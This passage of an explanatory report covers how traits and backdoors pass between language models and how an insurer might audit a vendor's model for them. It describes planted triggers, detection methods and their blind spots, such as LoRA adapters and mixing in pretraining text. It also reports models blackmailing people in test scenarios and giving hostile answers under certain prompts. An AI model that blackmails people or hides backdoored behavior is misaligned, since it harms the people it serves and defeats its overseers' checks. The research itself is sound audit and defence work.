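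If the same curve continued, the measure would be 0.51 at generation 30 and 0.45 at generation 100. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the ten points used to fit the curve. Between generations five and ten, each model's value averaged 98.5% of its predecessor's. If that percentage stayed constant instead of continuing to rise, the measure would fall to about 0.15 by generation 100.

The behavioral rates are too noisy to show the shape of the decay. A curve that levels off at 23% fits them slightly better than one that falls steadily toward zero, but each model learned from the one before it, so the ten points are not independent.

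### Carrying a trait without showing it

All of these measurements used Qwen's default system prompt, which was also present throughout training. The researchers then tested generation ten without a system prompt and with one that introduced the model as ChatGPT.

| System prompt | Answers that name owls, out of 60 in each lineage | Questions with a positive internal measure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 12, 11 and 15 | 20 of 20 |
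| None | 0, 0 and 0 | 20 of 20 |
| ChatGPT | 1, 0 and 2 | 20 of 20 |

Removing the system prompt does not in itself stop a model from choosing owls, since the teachers still named them in 75% to 87% of their answers. But the last column makes the contrast look sharper than it is. Without the prompt, the students showed none of the behavior, but they also had less of the shift, as their internal measure fell to about 30% of its usual value.

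A positive internal measure also doesn't prove that the behavior was passed on. In a fourth lineage, the teacher answered the number task mostly in words, so the filter left only 444 examples for the first student. The students in that lineage never showed the trait in their behavior, yet under the default prompt their internal measure was 15% to 18% of their teacher's.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues therefore tested whether the shift could cause the behavior. They measured the average difference between a generation-ten student's activations and the base model's under the default prompt. Then they added a vector in that direction to the base model's activations as it wrote each token. With no system prompt, the base model named owls in 18.9% of its answers, about as often as with the default prompt (21.1%). When they used shifts from the neutral control or the fourth lineage instead, it never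 named owls.

The added vector was about 93% as long as the activations. At half that strength, the rate without a system prompt was only about 6%. Without the prompt, the students' weights may produce too small a shift to change their answers, which would explain why they don't show the trait.

Here, a model carries a trait if its weights contain a change that can produce the behavior, and expresses the trait only if the behavior appears in the test. A student may never express some of what it learns from its teacher. Blank and colleagues found that students learned even random steering vectors from their teachers' outputs, although such vectors correspond to no recognizable trait.

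### Testing in the context of training

Nief and colleagues traced the dependence on context to particular words. They switched a student's LoRA adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the default system prompt, and most of the acquired preference for cats or eagles remained. When they switched it on everywhere else, very little remained.

The dependence on context can also be gradual. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) fine-tuned models to name a favorite animal, then measured how much more probable the name became in 29 contexts outside the training data. The increase was larger in contexts where the model's activations more closely matched those in the training context, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94 in two models. The name became about 8,100 times as probable in a sentence about a feared animal, but only about 15 times as probable after "The capital of France is".

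Harmful traits can hide in the same way. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave harmful or hostile answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked for answers in a code template. The subject of a question can also trigger such answers. A model trained on ordinary recipes and poisonous fish recipes gave them 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

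An investigator should therefore test a model in the contexts it was trained in before concluding that a trait is absent. The insurer should ask the vendor for the system prompts, chat templates and sample conversations from every stage of training. It can then put its 500 questions to the model under each of those prompts and in the setting customers will use. If the leaning appears only under an old training prompt, customers may never encounter it, but a later change to the product's instructions could bring it out.

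A result of zero also needs a margin of error. If a model never names owls in answer to 20 questions, the 95% confidence interval for how often it would name them on similar questions still extends to 16%. No one has shown that a model that no longer expresses a trait has stopped passing it on, and Vo, Nguyen and colleagues leave that question for future work.

### How far the owl result extends

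The ten-generation study covers one harmless trait, one base model and one kind of adapter, and its lineages were unusually likely to pass the trait on. The researchers trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seeds. All eight named owls in every answer, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Two of the three lineages used seeds picked because that share was high, so the decay rates don't represent a typical teacher.

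Students trained on more of the filtered data named owls much more often. On an earlier set of questions, a student trained on one teacher's full set of filtered numbers named owls 36.7% of the time, while students trained on 444 of those examples did so 3.9% of the time. A stronger trait in the teacher may be harder to pass on through a filter. Two teachers with larger adapters wrote about owls in 83% and 72% of their number answers. The filter removed most of that output, and their first students named owls in 1.7% and 0% of answers.

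A more basic limitation is that the internal measure requires the teachers. To build the direction, an investigator must already suspect a trait and have models known to have it. The steering test needs only the weights of the suspect model and its base, but someone still has to decide which behavior to count. The vendor or an independent examiner would have to run either test for the insurer.

Studies that follow a single trait can also mislead if researchers report mainly the traits that happened to transfer. The LessWrong post *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* recommends choosing several traits in advance, training a student for each, and scoring every student on every trait. The investigator then fits

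score = overall average + student effect + trait effect + γ

where γ applies only when the trait is the one that the student's own teacher had. If training on numbers makes every Qwen model fonder of dragons, the trait effect absorbs that change. A γ reliably above zero means that students gained their own teachers' traits in particular. For the insurer, the traits could be preferences for five different repair chains.

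### Repeated training on a model's own text

The preference for owls weakened as models passed it on through numbers, but a trait might grow if each model learned from text that openly displayed it. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* with seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and pessimism about Nvidia's stock. For each trait, they fine-tuned a model on examples, trained a fresh copy of the starting model on that model's answers, and repeated the cycle. A language model scored each trait's strength from 1 to 100.

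In most runs the trait faded or stayed level, in some cases for 20 cycles. A run counted as amplifying the trait if the trait's score was at least 15 points above the first model's in the fourth cycle or later. In the experiments where models learned from free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs met this threshold.

Amplification was also fragile when the models learned from chat answers. The optimistic trait grew in some runs that began with 24 examples, but with 26 it had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. When the researchers repeated one of the successful runs ten times with new random seeds, the trait never grew. The final model in the original run scored near the maximum for optimism, but mostly by repeating lucky emojis.

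By contrast, preference training amplified traits under a wide range of settings, and the models often stayed coherent. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. They took the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, and continued each cycle from the latest weights. When they instead restarted each cycle from the original weights, amplification mostly disappeared.

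This is probably because imitation gives each new model a fixed target, which it usually falls short of, while continual preference training moves the current model further from the original in every cycle. The experiments used small data sets and only 12 test questions per trait, so they can't show how often this happens in commercial training. They still give the insurer a reason to ask whether each update started from the base or from the previous version. If the vendor keeps training the same weights on customers' ratings, and customers prefer answers that name a familiar repair chain, a slight leaning toward that chain could grow with each update.

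### Which leanings come from pretraining

A single model also has a lineage of training stages, each of which starts from the previous stage's weights. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed such a lineage in Olmo-3-7B, whose developer has published its weights at every main stage. They used 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as a random popular butterfly. They made each request 30 times directly, then placed it in 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. The depth of a bias is

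depth = direct rate × reframed rate

The direct rate is the share of direct answers that give the model's most common choice, and the reframed rate is the share of scenarios in which the model makes that same choice. After supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), Olmo chose the monarch butterfly in 100% of direct answers and 93% of scenarios, a depth of 0.93. For a random number, it chose 42 in 73% of direct answers but only 13% of scenarios, a depth of about 0.10. A bias counts as deep if the direct rate is above 0.65 and the depth is above 0.40, and as shallow if only the direct rate is above its threshold. A choice that appears in every direct answer can therefore count as deep even if it appears in fewer than half of the scenarios.

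| Stage of Olmo-3-7B | Deep biases (% of requests) | Shallow biases (% of requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.8 | 25.0 |
| Preference and reinforcement training | 12.6 | 38.9 |

The steady share of deep biases suggests that most of them date from pretraining, but the biases making up that share could differ at each stage, so comparing answers directly gives better evidence. The fine-tuned model had the same favorite answer as the pretrained model for 20.7% of its shallowest biases and 62.3% of its deepest. Deeper biases are therefore more likely to date from pretraining, although more than a third of the deepest had a different favorite answer before fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) had already identified pretraining as the main source of models' cognitive biases, with a small contribution from randomness in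 training.

Vo, Dang and colleagues also conclude that deep biases are harder to remove, but their results only partly support this. Further training on varied answers reduced deep biases by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. But there were more shallow biases to begin with, so the proportions removed were similar, at about 42% of the deep biases and 41% of the shallow ones. A system prompt that encouraged variety did remove a smaller share of the deep biases, about 15% compared with 23% of the shallow ones.

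The insurer can use the same measure by asking the model for a repair chain directly and then in 30 ordinary situations, such as a flat tire on the way to work. If the model keeps naming one chain, the declared base is a plausible source, and the insurer can put the same questions to it. The insurer should also ask a few unrelated models, because models may name a chain just because it is the best known.

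## Testing whether a backdoor was inherited

A backdoor affects a model's behavior only when its trigger is present, unlike the preferences discussed so far, which appear in ordinary answers in at least some contexts. An investigator therefore has to compare how a model responds to the trigger with how it responds to similar inputs without it.

Suppose security researchers announce that a public model has a backdoor that makes it refuse any request ending with a certain odd string. The vendor used this model as a teacher. The insurer adds the string to 100 customer questions, and the vendor's model refuses 95 of them. This 95% attack success rate doesn't show that the model inherited the backdoor, because the model may refuse after any odd string. Someone may also have slipped poisoned examples into the vendor's training data, in which case the model could have learned the trigger even if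 the teacher had been clean.

### Comparing the trigger with other strings

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, developed a procedure for telling these explanations apart. They planted a harmless backdoor in teachers from three model families, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The trigger was the string "tq", and the hidden behavior was the fixed refusal "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." They trained some teachers with the trigger at the end of an instruction and others with it at a random point. Each teacher then answered 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger, and they trained a smaller model from the same family on the teacher's answers and token probabilities. There were three teachers for each combination of family and trigger position, for a total of 18 teacher–student pairs.

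Every teacher and student then received 120 new instructions in eight versions. One version contained the trigger, six contained control strings of the same length (such as "zx" and "qv"), and one was unchanged. The researchers summarized the answers as selectivity:

S = A − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C₆) / 6

Here A is the refusal rate with the trigger, and C₁ to C₆ are the refusal rates with the six control strings. A model that refuses only after the trigger scores 1, and a model that refuses equally often after the trigger and each control string scores 0.

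The Qwen teachers that learned a randomly placed trigger refused 96% of instructions with the trigger and 51% of those with a control string, so their selectivity was 0.96 − 0.51 = 0.45. Their students refused 16% and 19% respectively, a selectivity of −0.03. The students refused 12% of unchanged instructions, so they became slightly more likely to refuse in general but did not acquire the backdoor.

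Selectivity can also fall when a student inherits a backdoor. Gemma students that learned a randomly placed trigger still refused 79% of triggered instructions, but they also refused 26% of instructions with control strings, compared with 14% for their teachers, so they had acquired a broader version of the backdoor. Investigators should therefore look at both refusal rates as well as the difference between them.

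### Training a student without the teacher

To find out what the teachers contributed, Sumit and colleagues trained more students on the same prompts without a teacher. These students learned from human-written answers for the ordinary prompts and the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered ones. The table shows the average selectivity of each group.

| Family | Trigger position | Teacher | Student with teacher | Student without teacher |
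|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | End | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama | End | 0.294 | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma | End | 0.866 | 0.805 | 0.771 |
| Qwen | Random | 0.450 | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Llama | Random | 0.612 | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Gemma | Random | 0.858 | 0.537 | 0.098 |

When the trigger came at the end, Llama students reached a selectivity of 0.886 without a teacher and 0.910 with one, so the poisoned examples explain nearly all of the result. The three Llama teachers had selectivities between 0.09 and 0.61, yet all their students scored about 0.91. This also suggests that the students learned which strings to react to from the examples. Qwen students needed the teacher, since they reached 0.513 with one and only 0.013 without.

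The Llama result shows that 150 triggered prompts paired with refusals are enough to create the backdoor, but it does not rule out the teacher as the source. In the distilled students' data, the backdoored teacher wrote the refusals, and a clean teacher would normally have answered the prompts. If the insurer finds such pairs in the vendor's archive, it still has to establish who or what wrote the refusals.

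The Qwen result is also less clear than it looks. Students trained on the teacher's text without its probabilities reached 0.398, about three-quarters of the way from 0.013 to 0.513. Their data contained the same refusals as that of students without a teacher, so the improvement came from the teacher's answers to the other 2,850 prompts. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a small student fits model-written text more easily than human-written text, which may leave it more capacity to learn the poisoned examples. If so, a clean teacher's ordinary answers might have helped just as much.

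### Where the trigger works

A student's backdoor may also work in fewer positions than its teacher's. Three Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of an instruction also refused in 44%, 84% and 89% of cases when it appeared in the middle. Their students refused 85% to 88% of the time when the trigger was at the end, but only 10% to 14% when it was in the middle. Gemma students trained without a teacher had the same limitation. Where the trigger worked therefore depended on the student's training data, and an investigator who tested it only in the middle would have greatly underestimated the backdoor.

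These experiments mainly tested one short trigger string, one refusal, and students with at most a billion weights. The controls did not include strings similar to the trigger, such as "TQ". In a smaller test that used a whole sentence as the trigger, Qwen students refused after it at least 95% of the time, but they also refused after other sentences 56% of the time, compared with 45% for their teachers. The researchers added the comparison without a teacher after seeing the main results, so that comparison should be replicated.

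### Clean data and other routes

In Sumit and colleagues' experiments, no student acquired the backdoor when the prompts contained no triggers. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, found much the same with six existing backdoors that made Llama 2 models answer harmful requests. With the trigger present, the teachers gave harmful answers 10% to 93% of the time, but students distilled on ordinary instructions did so less than 6% of the time. The paper also shows that an attacker can build a backdoor that survives distillation on clean data. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, found that on-policy distillation can carry a backdoor too. If a training archive doesn't contain the trigger, the student is therefore less likely to have inherited the backdoor from its teacher, but inheritance is still possible.

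### Weaknesses inherited from the base

Weaknesses that nobody planted also often persist in a base model's descendants. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. They started with 75 base models, three pretrained separately on each of 25 data sets, and made two versions of each by applying the same safety training with the examples in a different order. They then measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

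| What two models share | Average correlation of their failures |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but not the same run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The prompts that worked on a model therefore depended much more on the weights it started from than on the data those weights were trained on. Repeating a pretraining run from the same random seed did not reproduce the same weaknesses either. Models from the repeated runs had a correlation of only 0.844 with one another and with models from the original run.

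The pattern of failures also identified the correct base among all 75 every time, and 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough 98% of the time. But all the models had about a billion weights or fewer. Both copies of each base also went through the same kind of safety training, so the match may be weaker after a different fine-tune.

A descendant's weakness may be new even if it depends on inherited components. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) examined a security model fine-tuned from Llama and traced its classification of inputs to attention heads inherited from the base. Fine-tuning had made these heads more specialized, which created new ways to evade the classifier. To show that the base had the same weakness, the investigator therefore has to try the same inputs on it.

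### Subtracting the base model's weights

If nobody knows the trigger, the investigator can look for signs of a backdoor in the weights that changed. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026, subtract the base model's weights from the descendant's and split the difference into simple parts:

ΔW = W(descendant) − W(base) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

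Each v is a pattern in a layer's input, u is the direction in which the change pushes the output when that pattern appears, and σ is the strength of the push. Suppose v₁ is (0.6, 0.8) and σ₁ is 5. The input (3, 4) has a match of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 with v₁, so the change moves the output 5 × 5 = 25 units along u₁. The input (4, −3) has the same length but a match of zero, so the change doesn't move the output along u₁. A trigger that fine-tuning has taught the model to recognize can behave like the first input.

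Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. They run ordinary conversations through the model and record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. A later conversation raises an alarm if its similarity to any direction falls outside the recorded range. If the conversations come in random order, the latest of n sets a new high or low in a given direction with probability 2/n, so the false alarm rate for t directions is at most about 2t/n.

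Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and training method. In eight of them, the method flagged 93% to 100% of conversations that contained the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words were common in the ordinary conversations used to set the ranges. On five models with backdoors planted during reinforcement learning, it flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts, while a black-box detector caught 0.3% to 32% at a 2% false-positive rate. When they analyzed the descendant's weights without the base model's, the results were unreliable, ranging from perfect to nearly random.

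Subtracting a base model's weights from those of a descendant reveals only what changed after the base. A backdoor already in the base is in both sets of weights and mostly cancels out, so one that shows up in the difference probably entered during the training between the two models. An investigator who has the weights of every model in a lineage can compare each one with its immediate parent to find the step at which the backdoor appeared, but the base itself needs separate tests.

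### Checking what the difference means

The method in *Watch the Weights* can flag an unknown trigger when somebody uses it, but can't identify it before then. Other researchers have tried to read the hidden behavior or the trigger from the weights. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) converted the output directions into ranked lists of words and tested this on five backdoors, including one that made the model bring up whales. In 11 of 12 tests, the best method put a word related to the hidden behavior in the top ten of 72,558 words.

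They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One of the backdoors switched off refusals, and its low-rank version seemed easy to detect because refusal words ranked near the top. But these words ranked just as high in the control, so the ranking showed only that training had affected refusals, not that a trigger turned them off. Similarly, their search for the triggers ranked three of the five at or near the top, but also ranked them high in the controls, which had learned to recognize the triggers without having a backdoor.

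Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used ordinary fine-tunes of the same base as controls. Even two unrelated clean fine-tunes ranked tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78, so a raw score mostly reflects the base. Khilar therefore calculated how unusual each token's score was:

z = (score in the suspect − average score in the clean fine-tunes) / standard deviation in the clean fine-tunes

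For a model whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method's top candidate was "ledger". For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top candidate was part of the trigger. But when Khilar restored the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method can therefore point to a trigger without locating the weights that make the backdoor work.

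Comparing models' outputs can reveal backdoors that comparing their weights misses. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page summary of how a small coding model's weights had changed, with a description of what the update was supposed to do. The backdoor made the coding model send web requests to the wrong address. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models with full fine-tuning and 7 of 320 clean ones, but none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. When Bulut instead showed it which tokens the update made more likely on six example tasks, it flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned backdoored models and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters.

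When the description allowed the change of address, the reviewing model flagged only one of the 47. The insurer should therefore give any examiner a written account of what the vendor agreed to change, so the examiner can tell unexpected behavior from requested behavior.

### An audit checklist

The insurer can carry out the first three steps with text access alone. The others need the vendor's training data or weights, which an independent examiner could inspect for the insurer.

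1. Write down the suspected trigger, the hidden behavior and the rule for counting it before testing.
2. Give the delivered model, its declared base and the suspected teacher the same instructions with the trigger, with at least six similar control strings, and unchanged. Include near misses, such as the trigger in capital letters.
3. Repeat the test with the trigger at the beginning, middle and end, and under any known training prompts. Report the separate rates as well as the selectivity.
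4. Search the training data for the trigger, and find out who wrote the answers that follow it.
5. Train several students from the declared base with the suspected teacher, several on the same prompts without it, and several with the triggered prompts removed.
6. If the trigger is unknown, compare each model with its immediate parent using both weights and outputs. Use clean fine-tunes of the same parent as controls.
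7. Add every candidate trigger to ordinary prompts and check whether it actually changes the model's behavior.

If the declared base reacts selectively to the trigger, inheritance through the weights is the simplest explanation. If it doesn't, the backdoor came from later training, and steps 4 and 5 can help separate the teacher's contribution from the data's.

### When the audit finds nothing

A negative result is most informative when the investigator knows the trigger and has tried it in several positions. If the trigger is unknown, a model that answers 10,000 customer questions without a suspicious response may still misbehave when a question contains the trigger. Trying every possible trigger is feasible only for the shortest ones. There are 676 two-letter strings in lowercase English, but a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 5.8 billion billion four-token sequences.

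Weight comparisons also miss some kinds of backdoor far more often than others. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that the vendor's update redirects web requests. If the update used full fine-tuning, a clean report would lower that to about 1.7% at Bulut's rates. If it were a LoRA adapter, the chance would stay at 10%, because the method found none of the backdoors in LoRA adapters. The method also missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address.

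Legitimate training choices can also hide the evidence. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that fine-tuning shifts a model's activations in a readable way, but that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data largely removes the shift.

Khilar reviews proofs that an attacker can hide a backdoor in certain kinds of neural network so well that no efficient test can detect it, even one with access to all the weights. These proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. According to one argument that Khilar cites, an attacker who can only poison the training data can't hide a backdoor this well, because an investigator could reconstruct from the weights any trigger that training can teach.

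An examiner who finds no backdoor should report which triggers, positions and methods the audit covered, and how often those methods find known backdoors. To measure that detection rate, the examiner can train several copies of the declared base to give a harmless, fixed refusal in response to a trigger, using the vendor's training settings and a similar mix of data. A colleague who doesn't know the trigger then audits these copies alongside clean ones.

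## Finding which ancestor a trait came from

An investigator with a family tree and a fixed test for a trait can try to find the step at which the trait entered the lineage. Testing every model is enough if they all still exist, but if the vendor has deleted some of the intermediate models, the investigator has to infer their behavior from the models that remain.

### Placing the gain on the tree

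Suppose the vendor made six models, A through F, from the public base model R by way of four intermediate models that it has since deleted. In the insurer's test, A, B, D and E clearly favor one repair chain, and C and F don't.

```
R
├── F   no
└── U
    ├── V
    │   ├── A   yes
    │   └── B   yes
    └── W
        ├── C   no
        └── Y
            ├── D   yes
            └── E   yes
```

Walter Fitch's parsimony procedure finds the smallest number of changes that could have produced this pattern. As the phytools blog's *The Fitch algorithm for computing the parsimony score of a character* (2023) explains, the procedure works from the tips of the tree to the root. Each tip starts with a set containing its observed state. If the sets of an ancestor's two children overlap, the ancestor gets the overlap. If they don't, it gets both sets combined, and the count of changes goes up by one.

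| Ancestor | Children's sets | Ancestor's set | Changes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | {yes}, {yes} | {yes} | 0 |
| Y | {yes}, {yes} | {yes} | 0 |
| W | {no}, {yes} | {yes, no} | 1 |
| U | {yes}, {yes, no} | {yes} | 0 |
| R | {no}, {yes} | {yes, no} | 1 |

The pattern needs at least two changes, and three histories manage with two:

- U gained the trait and C later lost it.
- V and Y gained the trait separately.
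- R already had the trait, and C and F lost it.

The insurer can check the last of these by testing R, which is public. If R lacks the trait, one gain and one loss remain tied with two separate gains. If U gained the trait, a single training run explains all four models. If V and Y gained it separately, the vendor has two runs to investigate and should look for something the runs had in common, such as a data set.

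The table lists only "yes" for U, because that state requires the fewest changes among the models below U. Anyone relying on the table alone would therefore miss the tie with the history that has two gains. Finding every equally short history takes a second pass, from the root back to the tips. Biologists have conventions for choosing among ties. *The Fitch algorithm*, a guide to the procedure, describes one that gives an ambiguous ancestor the feature, so that more of its later occurrences count as inherited. This convention is reasonable for tails, but it adds no evidence about U.

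Knowing how often traits appear and disappear can break the tie. Fitch's count gives gains and losses equal weight, but there is reason to doubt that assumption in real lineages. Laufer and colleagues found that when a model's license, language or task differed from its parent's, the changes mostly went in particular directions.

Suppose a training run gives a model this leaning with probability a = 0.02 and removes an existing one with probability b = 0.10. One gain and a loss is then more probable than two gains by a factor of

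(b / a) × [(1 − b) / (1 − a)]³ = 5 × 0.77 ≈ 3.9

The cubed term covers three steps in each history where nothing changed, with the trait surviving in one history and failing to appear in the other. But if the vendor's records show that V and Y trained on the same conversations, and that these give a model the leaning 30% of the time, two separate gains become about 58 times as probable as one gain and a loss.

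Either way, the result is a hypothesis about models that nobody has tested. C may still have the leaning but express it only under an old training prompt, in which case there was no loss to explain. A model that names the chain in 19% of its answers will count as a "no" if the threshold is 20%. If D is a merge of two models, the tree is wrong. If a copy of U is found in a backup, testing it would give better evidence than any of these calculations.

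### From a training step to a source

Correctly locating where a trait was gained identifies only the training step, and that step's starting weights, prompts or answers could each be responsible. The direct way to separate their effects is to repeat the training, replacing one and keeping the others the same.

Suppose an examiner trains two base models on each of two sets of conversations and measures how often the results name the repair chain:

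| | Vendor's conversations | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Declared base | 40% | 12% |
| Another base | 34% | 8% |

Swapping the conversations changes the rate by 28 points with one base and 26 with the other. Swapping the base changes it by 6 or 4 points, so the conversations are the main source. If the top left figure had been the only high one, the leaning would have required both the declared base and the vendor's conversations.

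*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* used this design, which it calls cross-tuning, to study 32 cognitive biases. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on their own and each other's instruction data, with three random seeds per combination. Exchanging the data would show little if both models' usual fine-tuned versions behaved alike, so the researchers chose two models whose versions had clearly different biases. On one test of whether a believable conclusion distorts a model's judgment of an argument, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50.

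Overall, the biases came mainly from pretraining. But before fine-tuning, the two base models scored close to zero (0.04 and −0.03) on the test just described. A base model may therefore determine how a trait develops without showing the trait in its own answers, so a score near zero doesn't fully rule it out as the source.

### The Gemini and Olmo pipelines

In 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team used exchanges to find out why some unwanted traits stay in Gemini even after developers filter out the training answers that show them. The team had already found, in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, that pretrained Gemini models given only supervised fine-tuning scored about the same on safety tests as the finished products, which made later reinforcement learning an unlikely source of the traits.

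The team studied three traits:

- *Date confusion*: the model doubts that the year is really 2026. The test asks for summaries of 800 documents dated 2026.
- *Blackmail*: the model blackmails someone in a contrived scenario that gives it the opportunity.
- *Negative emotion*: the tester repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and another model rates the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.

For comparison, the team needed a second pipeline with a different base, prompts and answers, whose final model lacked the traits, and chose Olmo 3. This comparison was weaker for blackmail because the final Olmo model almost never identified opportunities for it, and so may have lacked the ability more than the inclination.

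The team listed seven possible reasons why filtering fails.

| Possible reason | How it would work | Where the cause lies |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter misses weak versions of the trait, which generalize to strong ones | Answers |
| Subliminal learning | Answers pass on the trait without showing it | Answers |
| Persona from pretraining | Answers teach the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts what it learned about Gemini in pretraining | Answers |
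| Persona from fine-tuning | The remaining answers still suggest an assistant that has the trait | Answers |
| Gaps in the prompts | No prompt covers situations like the test, so the model falls back on pretraining | Prompts |
| Harmful prompts | Some prompts lead to the trait even with good answers | Prompts |
| Fixed in pretraining | Any fine-tuning data would produce the trait | Base |

The team then drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and trained copies of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different answers to them. One copy learned from the answers Olmo had originally trained on, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. The others learned from new answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. The post shows the scores only in charts, but the pattern is clear:

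| Base | Prompts | Answers | Date confusion and blackmail | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini's | Gemini's | Present | Present |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Olmo's | Gemini 3.1 Pro's | Present | Lower |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Olmo's | Olmo's | Mostly absent | Lower |
| Olmo 3 | Olmo's | Olmo's | Mostly absent | Lower still |

The second and third rows differ only in the answers, so the answers must account for most of the date confusion and blackmail. Olmo's answers removed these traits, so pretraining can't have fixed them. The traits also appeared without Gemini's own prompts, so those prompts aren't needed. Students of Kimi and GLM also scored higher when their teachers did, though not in proportion. Students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail.

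Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's, and after that the choice of teacher made little difference. Gemini's prompts may have drawn out frustrated answers, or Olmo's may have left the model without guidance on how to react to repeated criticism. The team did not test which explanation is correct. The base model also mattered, since Gemini 3 Flash scored well above Olmo on negative emotion after the same training.

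### Exchanging answers and deleting them

The team next looked for the answers responsible. From the 10,000 prompts, it picked out 734 for which Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and treated them differently from the rest.

| The 734 date prompts | The other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Mostly absent |
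| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present |

Blackmail followed the same pattern with the 540 prompts for which either answer involved role-play. Swapping the teacher on about 5% to 7% of the prompts removed each trait, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect.

Gemini's answers to the date prompts were sufficient to produce date confusion but not necessary, since the trait survived without them. The post nonetheless describes these prompt sets as both sufficient and necessary for the traits. An exchange removes the suspect answers and also trains the model on different behavior in the same situations. Deletion only removes the answers, so in those situations the model can still fall back on what it learned elsewhere. A successful exchange therefore shows that certain answers can control a trait, but doesn't show whether the trait has other sources too.

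As a baseline, the team replaced randomly chosen answers. Date confusion changed smoothly with the share of answers that came from Gemini, so a random 7% should have produced only about 7% of the effect. The date prompts had a far larger effect than that, and none of the other sets the team tried had a larger effect than its size would predict.

Blackmail was harder to trace to particular answers. Even small random shares of Gemini's answers had a large effect, and so did almost every set the team chose, including 89 prompts from one safety data set, each refused by at least one model. The team's explanation is that Gemini readily plays roles and that students pick up this habit, which leads to blackmail in the test scenario. If so, the students inherited a broader trait than the one the test measured. A leaning toward one repair chain could similarly come from a broader habit of recommending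 the best-known brand.

The date result still needs independent confirmation. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post asked for the test prompts and reported that, in a quick trial, Google's open Gemma models showed only slightly more doubt about the date than Qwen did.

### A replication with open models

Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the earlier paper on steering vectors, repeated parts of the study with models that anyone can download. For blackmail, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run of the scenario. The student, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had already been through chat training. It learned from Gemma's answers to 20,000 prompts of the kind used for Olmo.

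| Nemotron's training | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond Nvidia's own | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Role-play answers rewritten by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |

The role-play prompts made up only 4.2% of the data. Three training runs on the full data gave blackmail rates between 21% and 31%, so the drop to 8.7% is much larger than the variation between runs. This supports the original finding with a different teacher, student and replacement. But blackmail did not pass to every student. When Conmy trained the base version of Qwen3.5-9B on Gemma's answers, it blackmailed in at most 1% of runs.

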